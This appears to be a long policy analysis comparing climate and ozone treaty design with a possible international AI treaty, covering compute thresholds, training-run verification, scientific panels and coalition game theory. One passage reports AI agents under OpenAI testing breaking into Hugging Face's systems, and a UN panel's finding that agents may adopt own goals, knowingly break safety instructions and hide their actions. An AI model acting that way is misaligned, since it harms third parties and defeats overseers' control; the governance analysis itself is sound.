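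backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold could then still catch the very largest models, but it would miss others that are nearly as capable.

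Progress also seems to be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a two-year ratification would span as much progress as four years at the earlier rate.

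The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and that the speed-up was only 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so the evidence for the trend does not come from one company alone.

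### The case for waiting, and the case against

One argument for a framework convention, which these numbers support, is that detailed rules written now will soon be wrong. Villalobos and Maas base this argument on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. As a technology spreads, companies invest in it, people build their work around it and armed forces may come to depend on it, so it becomes hard to change just as its effects become clear.

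Leaving the precise limits to a later protocol works only if governments get the evidence and act on it before the technology becomes too entrenched to control. They did this for ozone with a few years to spare. But armed forces have been developing and buying autonomous weapons throughout thirteen years of talks. A framework convention does not by itself slow this down, so governments that start with one could end up delaying limits until the technology is hard to control.

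Another objection to waiting is that the harm may come first. Waiting matters little if governments can repair whatever happens in the meantime, but some harm from AI might be irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that a protocol would have prevented. A delay as long as Montreal's then carries a risk of about 1.3 per cent, and one as long as Kyoto's about 7 per cent. Waiting would have to improve the rules enough to justify that risk. Nobody knows the true yearly figure, and people who think it is close to zero will find waiting more attractive.

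A fast updating procedure weakens the case for leaving all the detail to later protocols, at least for rules whose subject governments can already define. Supporters of the two-stage approach can argue that a rushed treaty may do more harm than a late one, because a bad rule could stay in place for decades. But the parties risk much less by writing an imperfect number into the first treaty if they can revise it within a few months.

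### Deadlines, triggers and technical bodies

Villalobos and Maas suggest that an AI convention could require its parties to negotiate particular protocols, perhaps by set deadlines. Deadlines cannot force governments to agree, and their record is mixed. The ozone negotiators met their deadline for a protocol in 1987. The parties to the climate convention held the first review of their commitments on time but never held the second.

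A requirement to update a treaty's rules would have more force if a default change took effect whenever the parties failed to agree. For example, a treaty could lower its compute threshold by a fixed factor every six months unless the parties voted for a different number. Governments that wanted weaker rules would then have to win a vote instead of just blocking one. The ozone protocol works partly like this, since its limits tighten on dates set years in advance. But if training efficiency improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, the threshold would soon cover many harmless models.

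Treaties can also base a duty on what a model can do instead of how much compute was used to train it. A rule for any model that can give a non-expert working instructions for a biological weapon would not go out of date when training became cheaper. But capability is harder to measure, because regulators can estimate compute before training begins but often have to test a trained model to learn what it can do.

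OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would stop at an agreed level until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the main flaw in a compute threshold. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a complete system would have to make up for this one's drawbacks.

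A workable compromise might combine a compute threshold with tests of the models themselves. Developers whose models exceeded a low threshold would have to test them, and the results would determine what further duties apply. If the threshold became outdated and was three times too high, the treaty would miss some models that needed testing, but it would not automatically treat every model above the threshold as dangerous.

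Some treaty rules change as technology does, without a vote. The 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides requires governments to base emission standards for major new sources on the "best available technologies which are economically feasible". An annex describes suitable technologies, but only as guidance. An AI treaty could require the best available methods for testing and securing models. But governments would disagree about which methods were best, and a company could argue that the strictest ones were too expensive.

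A technical body could settle such questions faster than diplomats could. The ozone panels only advise, but an AI treaty could let its experts change a threshold within limits the parties set. For verification, Villalobos and Maas suggest that if governments cannot agree on a detailed system at first, the convention could create a basic one and let the COP develop it without a protocol.

The main danger is that many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and that it can obstruct better efforts if it fails. The remedies they discuss include regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless governments renew it. A sunset clause would be risky for a safety limit, because the limit would lapse if governments deadlocked over renewing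 it.

### What states give up

Under all the faster procedures, a state agrees in advance to something it has not yet seen. Tacit acceptance commits a state the least, since its government can still object and avoid the new rule. If one of the few states with frontier AI developers objected, the rule would miss many of the models it was meant for. An ozone adjustment avoids this problem because it also binds the parties that voted against it.

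Governments accepted this for ozone partly because an adjustment could change only the amounts and dates in controls they had already ratified for each substance. The original voting rule also protected the biggest users, since the countries voting for an adjustment had to account for at least half of total consumption. In 1990, in an amendment published by UNEP, the parties replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries. The largest consumers lost their veto, and developing countries as a group gained one when the parties needed those countries to join.

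When Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the protocol to include later adjustments, as *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* notes. Other decisions by the parties have less force in American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat a decision about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, as law that American courts could enforce, saying that this would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. An AI treaty that let a COP or an expert panel set binding limits would raise the same questions, so its drafters would need to define that power precisely before the Senate voted.

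A vote weighted by computing power would reassure the United States and perhaps China, but it could let either of them block any tightening. Separate majorities, as in the ozone protocol, would give other countries more influence but could subject a leading AI power to limits it had opposed. That power would probably reject such a rule for models it considered vital to its security. It might accept a rule that let the parties lower only the compute threshold above which models need testing, and by no more than an agreed factor each year. Governments would still have to ratify a ban or a new category of controlled models, which might be the changes they need most urgently.

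## Shared science, reporting and checking compliance

Under the climate treaties, a scientific panel assesses the evidence, governments report their emissions using common methods, experts review the reports, and a committee contacts parties that fail to file them. The Kyoto Protocol also had a penalty for countries that missed their targets, while the Paris Agreement has none. An AI treaty could use much of this system, but it would lack a common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and its parties would have far less time to discover that a report was late or false.

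### The climate panel

Volunteer scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to reduce emissions. A synthesis report then combines the results. The panel's rules require its reports to be relevant to policy but neutral about it (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*).

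A full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years and ends with governments approving the summary of each report line by line. The procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later at a COP. Observers credit the 2013 and 2014 reports with shaping the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

Governments also control the panel's budget and timetable, so they can delay its work. The current cycle began in July 2023, and governments have since failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the three main reports. They disagree over whether all three must be ready for the second global stocktake in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the strongest supporters of waiting until after the stocktake to publish the reports on impacts and on reducing emissions.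 Those who favour a later date argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts.

The meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest timetable and in July 2029 under the slowest. Even the fastest would deliver only one of the three reports before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

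On 4 December 2026, after another online session, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided on the timetable by the end of 2026.

### National inventories

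Nobody measures the gas coming out of every chimney and exhaust pipe. Governments instead estimate emissions from each kind of source:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure the amount of an activity, such as how much coal power stations burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it emits 10 million × 2.4 = 24 million tonnes. The inventory adds up these results for every source.

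The IPCC publishes the standard methods, along with default factors for countries that have not measured their own. Figures for fossil fuels are fairly reliable because governments tax fuel and companies trade it, which creates records that reviewers can compare with an inventory. Methane from rice fields and carbon from cleared forests are much harder to estimate.

### Reports and reviews under the Paris Agreement

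Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires each party to file a biennial transparency report covering its greenhouse gas inventory and its progress towards its nationally determined contribution (NDC). Developed countries must also report the support they give to others. The inventory may end up to two years before the report is due, or three years for developing countries that need the extra time. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, as UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* notes.

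A team of experts then checks whether the report follows the rules. The team may recommend improvements but may not judge whether the party's NDC is ambitious enough. Afterwards, other parties can question the government about its report. The rules, as quoted by EnviroNews Nigeria, describe the whole process as "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty".

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. By 15 April 2025, 109 countries had filed one, according to UN Climate Change (2025). Sustainability Magazine's *COP30* puts these countries' share of global emissions in 2020 at about 75 per cent. In September 2025, 37 countries had yet to submit at least one mandatory report. The table shows the position on 10 July 2026, taken from UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) of the Paris compliance committee.

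| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| Reports from parties that had to file | 105 of 119 |
| Reports from the least developed countries and small island states | 28 of 75 |
| Expert reviews carried out | 84 |
| Parties that had taken questions from other parties | 49 of 194, with 37 more scheduled for November |

Most governments eventually reported, including some that had never produced a full inventory before. Checking the reports is further behind, and 108 parties will still have to answer questions about their first reports when the second ones are due on 31 December 2026.

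### The Article 15 committee and Kyoto's enforcement branch

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement created a committee of 12 experts to promote compliance. In 2025 it opened 208 cases, mostly over missing NDCs and transparency reports, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee calls itself "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can write to a government, offer a consultation, recommend a plan of action and formally record that a document is missing.

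C2ES counted about 59 cases still open in August 2026. It is hard to tell how much the committee's letters helped close the others, because many governments were already preparing their late documents. Twelve parties had not answered any letters by July. Committee members disagreed even about whether to name those parties publicly, and postponed the decision until September.

The committee has less power over flawed or misleading reports than over late or missing ones. It can open a case on its own when a party files nothing, but it needs the party's consent to examine "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report. By July 2026 it had not agreed on what counts as significant or persistent.

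Kyoto's compliance committee had an advisory branch and an enforcement branch. After the final review of its emissions, a country that had exceeded its allowance had 100 days to buy enough units to cover the excess. If it still fell short, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne over. The extra 30 per cent worked like interest, so that a government couldn't borrow from its future allowance without penalty. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could no longer sell units.

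The branch never imposed the 1.3-tonne penalty. Canada was the most likely to face it, but it announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left before the final accounting. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, so they had no later allowance to deduct it from. The penalty also had a weak legal basis. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for binding consequences, but the parties adopted the penalty by an ordinary decision.

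The branch had more success with a smaller sanction. It suspended Greece from emissions trading in 2008 because of problems with its inventory system, and later did the same to Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine. Each regained its rights within a year, after correcting the faults. This sanction took effect at once, and several of these countries had surplus units they wanted to sell.

### Scientific panels for AI

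Two international bodies now assess the science of AI. The older one grew out of a summit the UK hosted in 2023, where 28 countries and the EU backed a scientific report on advanced AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the idea to climate change, where a shared understanding of the science was an important early step towards joint action. The report's mandate is to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, without recommending particular policies.

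One hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first full edition of the report. They included nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

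The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel must produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs on urgent topics. It covers only non-military AI, so it cannot give governments a shared assessment of military uses, which many of them worry about most.

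The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the UN General Assembly created the panel. The *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a risk is clear. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027.

The panel's first brief concerned an incident only a few months old, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel found that people had overlooked basic security practices, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions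 and hide what they are doing. A second brief, in November, dealt with testing AI in local languages (allAfrica).

The panel can work this quickly because no UN body has to approve its findings. But governments have not committed themselves to those findings, so a government can ignore one it dislikes more easily than an IPCC summary it helped to approve. A convention could reduce this problem by letting the panel publish immediately and requiring the COP to respond within a few months.

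Copying the IPCC's schedule would be a mistake. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the UN AI panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports, and more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's.

Neither AI body can require companies to provide data. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but, as UNRIC's *AI explained* points out, companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models. An AI convention would help more by giving the existing panels access to this information than by creating another panel.

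Besides adjusting thresholds, experts might help decide whether governments can relax a limit on AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a council whose approval governments would need first. Governments might resist, because the council could be more cautious than they are or weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently. It would be easier to give the council narrower technical questions.

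### What to measure instead of tonnes

Governments can compare countries' emissions and divide up a total because every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect. AI has no comparable unit, since one dangerous model poses more risk than a thousand harmless ones. The main candidates for a substitute measure are training compute, tested capabilities and incidents.

Training compute is the easiest to calculate, in much the same way as an emissions inventory:

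training compute = number of chips × operations per second achieved by each chip × seconds

For example, 25,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days). But compute measures what goes into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

Experts disagree widely about how much compute should cause concern. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the first stage of training or also later refinement and the computation a model uses to answer questions.

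Capability tests come closer to measuring what governments want to know. But rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests developing tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be more persuasive than a written test but slower,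 and researchers would have to design a harmless substitute for the real task.

Because many results will be inconclusive, a treaty would have to specify who carries the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that regulators will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty to cap training compute, want developers to show that a model is safe. Weak tests would let a model through if regulators carried the burden, but would delay it if developers did.

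Incident reports show what has gone wrong, including problems no test anticipated. Aviation and medicine have become safer partly by collecting reports of accidents and near misses. But a count of AI incidents would be a poor measure of compliance, since a country that reported honestly would look worse than one that concealed its failures. It would also be of little use in assessing the risk of a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

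Finke notes that conditions which are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Compute limits, for example, are easy to check but only roughly track how dangerous a model is. A requirement that models be "safe" has the right goal, but governments would argue about whether anyone had met it. Incident reports could help correct both kinds of rule by showing which dangerous models the thresholds and tests had missed.

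### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Most research on verifying an AI treaty begins with chips. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find large computing sites, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and both can count the chips. Software has none of these advantages, because anyone with a copy of a model can make another.

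A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Parties could register each chip at the factory and record which data centre it goes to. Inspectors could visit the data centre to check that the chips were still there. The register would miss chips sold before it began and any that smugglers had diverted.

Satellites can help to find the data centres, whose cooling equipment and power connections are hard to hide. The amount of electricity a site uses gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. But neither satellite pictures nor electricity use shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

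A developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals during a declared training run and keep a record of the training data. To check the run, an inspector would choose one interval at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether it produced the next saved copy. This would take much less computing than repeating the whole run.

The method can expose a false description of a declared run, but not a run that the developer never declared. To find an undeclared run, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with what the site could have done. If the 25,000 chips in the earlier example could perform 10²⁶ operations in 116 days and the developer declared training runs totaling 4 × 10²⁵, it would have to account for the other 6 × 10²⁵. Some of that capacity might have been idle or used for customers, whose work the developer may have promised to keep private.

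Several parts of such a system are not ready. Engineers have proposed chips that record or limit their own use, but have not shown that these would withstand tampering by a government that possesses them. Inspectors also need ways to check a training run without learning company secrets, and these exist mostly as research projects. Repeating a run to verify it is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A developer might also split a run among smaller sites to avoid detection.

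Governments could start with simpler methods, such as site visits, chip sales records, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company management, and have the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The network could begin before tamper-proof chips exist, but it would depend on governments giving the auditors real access.

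### Late and false reports

The climate regime can tolerate slow checking because warming builds up over decades. Suppose a country conceals 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year and nobody notices for four years. The IPCC estimates about 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes, so the hidden emissions would add less than 0.0002°C. The country could also make up for much of the damage with deeper emissions cuts later.

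A developer could carry out the 116-day training run described above and release the model between two biennial reports. Even an annual report might miss the construction of the site, since one frontier data centre cited by Finke took only about four months to build. Once others had copied the model, a correct report would no longer help governments contain it.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident caused harm while OpenAI was still testing them. A safety report required only at a model's release would have come too late. An AI treaty would therefore need to require developers to notify inspectors before large training runs and to report serious incidents within days.

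False reports are also harder to detect for AI than for emissions. A country that understates its coal use leaves evidence in trade records and in the atmosphere. If a developer omits a worrying test result, there may be no evidence outside the company, and its own government may not know.

Those who think an AI treaty can be verified reply that large computing sites are few and visible. Some of the sites that handle the largest training runs use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could be there all the time. Building at the largest scale also gives more warning, since the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, according to figures Finke cites.

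This is a good argument for the largest runs today, but it will weaken if training keeps getting more efficient. At the sixfold yearly rate discussed earlier, a capability that now requires 25,000 chips would require about 4,200 after one year and 700 after two, for a run of the same length. These figures are probably too low, because efficiency gains may be smaller at small sites, but a site with a few thousand chips would already be much harder to find. Governments would learn more by starting inspections now, while the important sites are easy to find, than by waiting for a protocol to enter into force.

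They would also need to respond quickly when an inspection revealed a breach. Countries can leave the Paris committee's letters unanswered for a year, and a Kyoto-style deduction from a future allowance would come after the dangerous model existed. Kyoto's suspension of trading rights is a better precedent, because parties could stop supplying advanced chips to a country that refused inspectors. But this would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and the pressure on China would fall as it makes more of its own. Some researchers propose that parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt it by withholding a key. Finke's own analysis assumes that governments will not have such a system, in which case a country's main reason to comply would be its reputation.

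## Joining and leaving: all states, or first the few that build frontier AI

Governments can open an AI treaty to every state and accept weak duties at first, as they did with the climate convention. Or they can start with the few states that have frontier AI developers, agree on strong duties and admit others later. The better choice depends largely on what a state gains by staying out, and that gain differs between emissions and AI.

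### Whether a wide treaty has to be weak

Many international organisations start with far fewer members than their founders hope to have. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this can be a rational choice. Founders who leave out reluctant states can agree on stricter rules, and admit the others as they become willing to accept those rules.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven states, numbered from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the middle state, number six, gets the limit it prefers. If only the five most willing states form the treaty, they get the much stricter limit that state three prefers, but the other six promise nothing.

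Gilligan objects that treaties rarely hold all members to the same limit. In his model, states bargain over a separate level for each member. A reluctant state that promises a small cut therefore does not loosen anyone else's promise, and the others gain nothing by keeping it out. He points out that the founders of the world trade system in 1947 invited many states and admitted India the next year, though it was one of the most protectionist countries in the world.

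His model covers the bargain that creates a treaty, but members then have to run it. If they decide by consensus, each new member can block decisions, however light its own duties. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, therefore examines whether a treaty can become less effective as it grows, even if its founders faced no trade-off between depth and membership. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues add in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the duties are, how members monitor them and what rewards they offer. An AI treaty could thus require strict reporting from every member but set strict training limits for only a few.

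Giving states different duties can also deter those with the heaviest ones from joining, as the US Senate's objection to Kyoto showed. Cihon and colleagues think a central AI body will probably have to choose between strong rules and wide membership. They cite the concessions negotiators made to the United States in the Paris Agreement.

### When a state stays out

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, with each member better off inside than outside. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately.

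A simplified version of the model in Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows why. Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that joins pays 5 to cut its pollution, and its cut is worth 2 to every state, including itself:

payoff of a member = 2 × number of members − 5

payoff of an outsider = 2 × number of members

If all ten states join, each gets 2 × 10 − 5 = 15. But a state that leaves gets 2 × 9 = 18, because it still benefits from the other nine states' cuts without making its own. Others have the same reason to leave, until only three members remain, each getting 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. If one of these left, the remaining two would get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 each and would stop cutting too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 1, so all three stay.

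The stable treaty therefore has three members. Together the ten states get 45 (3 × 1 for the members and 7 × 6 for the outsiders), compared with 150 if all of them had joined. The number three depends on the payoffs chosen here, but *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) reports that a stable treaty in the field's standard model also has at most three members.

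Barrett also found that a self-enforcing treaty can include every state only when the total gain from cooperation is small. If the cost of joining is 19 instead of 5, all ten states stay in, because the treaty would collapse if any left. But each state gains only 2 × 10 − 19 = 1 from the treaty.

A penalty for non-members changes the result. Suppose the cost of joining is 5 again, and each member's trade restrictions reduce every outsider's payoff by 0.5. The table shows what one more state gets by joining or staying out.

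| Members already | Payoff if it joins | Payoff outside, no penalty | Payoff outside, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 13.5 |

Staying out is better in every row without the penalty, but the penalty makes joining better once seven states are members, and the rest then join. A treaty with only three members would not grow, because the penalty three states can impose is too small. In practice, the size of the members' markets matters more than their number. According to Gilligan, the Montreal Protocol's first members accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption, so its trade limits were a serious threat from the start.

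The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" on this principle. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he found that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable groups were those that cut emissions very little, while small trade penalties could hold a large group together. But the countries that pay for the penalties must be willing to impose them. Barrett stresses that a threat deters nobody if the members would be better off not carrying it out. The example above avoids this problem by assuming that trade restrictions cost the members nothing.

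Barrett argues that a treaty able to stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating. The most harm a cheating member can do is to behave as if it had left, so a penalty large enough to prevent leaving is also large enough to prevent cheating. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating, which is much less certain for AI than for trade in refrigerators.

### How holding back in AI differs from cutting emissions

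Greenhouse gases come from almost every state. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* favours smaller climate talks, but even it recommends including the twenty or so largest emitters. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build frontier AI. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most frontier AI, at least for a time.

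Agreement between two states may still be hard because they are rivals. If France cuts its emissions and Brazil does not, Brazil gets a slightly safer climate and perhaps some extra exports. If the United States delays a powerful model and China does not, China may gain a military or commercial lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such competition among the conditions that worsen every kind of AI risk, because it pushes developers to release systems before testing them adequately.

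But a race is also dangerous for the winner, because if a developer loses control of a model, its own country may suffer first. Whether two rivals can agree depends on how large they believe this danger is.

Suppose each of two states loses 5 in benefits from AI if it holds back. If only one holds back, it also loses 4 in relative power, and its rival gains 4. The danger falls only if both hold back, because either could cause a catastrophe. Each state then gains a safety benefit of 10 in one case and 7 in the other.

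| One state's choice | Rival holds back, safety worth 10 | Rival holds back, safety worth 7 | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 2 | −9 |
| Race | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If safety is worth 10, each state prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too, so the treaty needs good inspections more than penalties. If safety is worth only 7, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, and inspections alone will not help. A treaty would need a penalty or reward worth more than 2 to change that choice.

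The example ignores the possibility that one state's restraint might reduce the danger somewhat by itself, and that a state with a long lead could slow down for a while without losing it. The two governments may also disagree about the value of safety, so one could be ready for a treaty while the other was not. Still, the example shows why shared evidence about loss of control could do more for an AI treaty than evidence about warming did for the climate treaties. A government that learns that warming is worse than it thought still gains by letting others make the cuts, whereas one convinced that an AI race is likely to end in disaster for itself no longer wants to win it.

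The treaty would bind only states, but companies build the models, so each party would need a national law that lets it inspect developers and stop a training run. A company can rent computing power abroad more easily than a utility can move a power station, so a strict treaty might push training to countries outside it. Parties could reduce this risk by applying their rules to companies based in their territory wherever they train, but the rules would not cover companies based elsewhere.

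Not all developers oppose an agreement. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their support would be useful in the United States, where companies can lobby against ratification. But their statements are weak evidence that they would accept a treaty's specific limit on their own next model.

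### The case for inviting every state

States without frontier developers have good reasons to want a place in the talks. A catastrophe caused by a model they had no part in building could harm them, and they want access to AI for their hospitals, schools and businesses. If two powers wrote the treaty alone, they could appear to be trying to keep the technology for themselves.

Leaving states out of the talks can also make them unwilling to join later. The Council of Europe, a mostly European human rights organisation, negotiated the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Villalobos and Maas report that India has never joined and that Brazil stayed out until 2022, partly because neither helped write it. A plan to start with the few states that build frontier AI and add others later could face the same problem, because it depends on outsiders eventually accepting rules made by others.

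Another reason to include all states from the start is that training is becoming more efficient, so countries that could not build a dangerous model today may be able to in a few years. If they have already joined, they will have reporting duties and inspectors before they have anything to hide, whereas later each would have to be persuaded to join when that could mean giving up a capability it already has.

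However, a negotiation among many states gives governments with little at stake repeated chances to delay it. Some researchers therefore recommend starting with a critical mass, just enough important states to make an agreement worthwhile. Cihon and colleagues describe a proposal to cover military AI in separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that major powers could ratify at least some of them. They also mention the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which some scholars think helped climate policy by drawing pledges from countries that Kyoto did not bind. Those pledges were voluntary, so the partnership is a better precedent for getting reluctant powers to talk than for limiting what they do.

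Every state could join a framework convention and accept light duties, while a protocol would impose strict ones on the few states with frontier developers. This follows Gilligan's point about giving states different duties. To avoid repeating the dispute over Kyoto, the other states would need real duties too, such as reporting large purchases of chips and refusing to host training runs that broke the protocol's rules. American and Chinese negotiators could then tell their governments that restraint at home would not simply help a third country catch up.

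The protocol's own parties would have to control its decisions, as under Kyoto. Otherwise the convention's wide membership could bring back the veto problem.

### Access to chips, models and markets

A safer world benefits members and outsiders alike, so it gives no state a reason to join. Treaty-makers can create one by offering members a benefit that they can withhold from outsiders. Gilligan calls such benefits "excludable" and gives trade policy as an example, because a government can charge one country a lower tariff than another. For AI, the obvious candidates are access to chips, models and markets.

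Villalobos and Maas suggest that parties could open their markets only to companies that meet international standards of risk management. A company in a non-member country might then follow the standards to keep its customers. They also suggest offering some of the benefits of AI only to states that accept the treaty, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does with help on peaceful nuclear technology.

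Access to chips is a useful inducement to join for countries that want their own data centres but cannot make advanced chips. But neither chips nor export sales are likely to persuade the United States or China to give up what it considers a vital military capability. Inducements are therefore more likely to bring other states into a treaty that both have already accepted than to bring in either of them.

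Sharing the technology could also undermine the treaty's purpose. A country that received advanced chips for joining could keep them after leaving and use them to train a model above the limit. Supplying computing power from data centres in other member states would be safer, because the suppliers could cut it off. Countries that want independence from American or Chinese companies would find this less attractive.

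A shared laboratory could also give states a reason to join and stay. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals under which only a joint international institution would be allowed to develop models above a second, higher compute threshold. Members could share what it produced, and a state that left would lose its share. Finke observes that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member.

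Trade penalties may also conflict with World Trade Organization rules. Cihon and colleagues report that fear of such a conflict has led negotiators of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures. An AI treaty might rely on trade law's national security exceptions, but countries outside the treaty would probably challenge a ban that covered ordinary commercial software.

### How states have left the climate treaties

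All three climate treaties have nearly the same exit clause. A party may give notice once the treaty has bound it for three years, and it leaves one year after the UN receives the notice, or later if it prefers. It does not have to give a reason.

Canada is the only country to have left the Kyoto Protocol. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first target period ended, so it never had to make up for emitting more than its allowance. In a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), an international research institute, Nordhaus said that countries had dropped out of Kyoto one by one as cutting emissions became costly, and that "there were no penalties for dropping out". That is true of Canada, but Japan and Russia avoided new targets without leaving.

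The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, but under the exit clause it did not take effect until 4 November 2020, four years after the agreement entered into force. President Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle notes, after 107 days outside the agreement.

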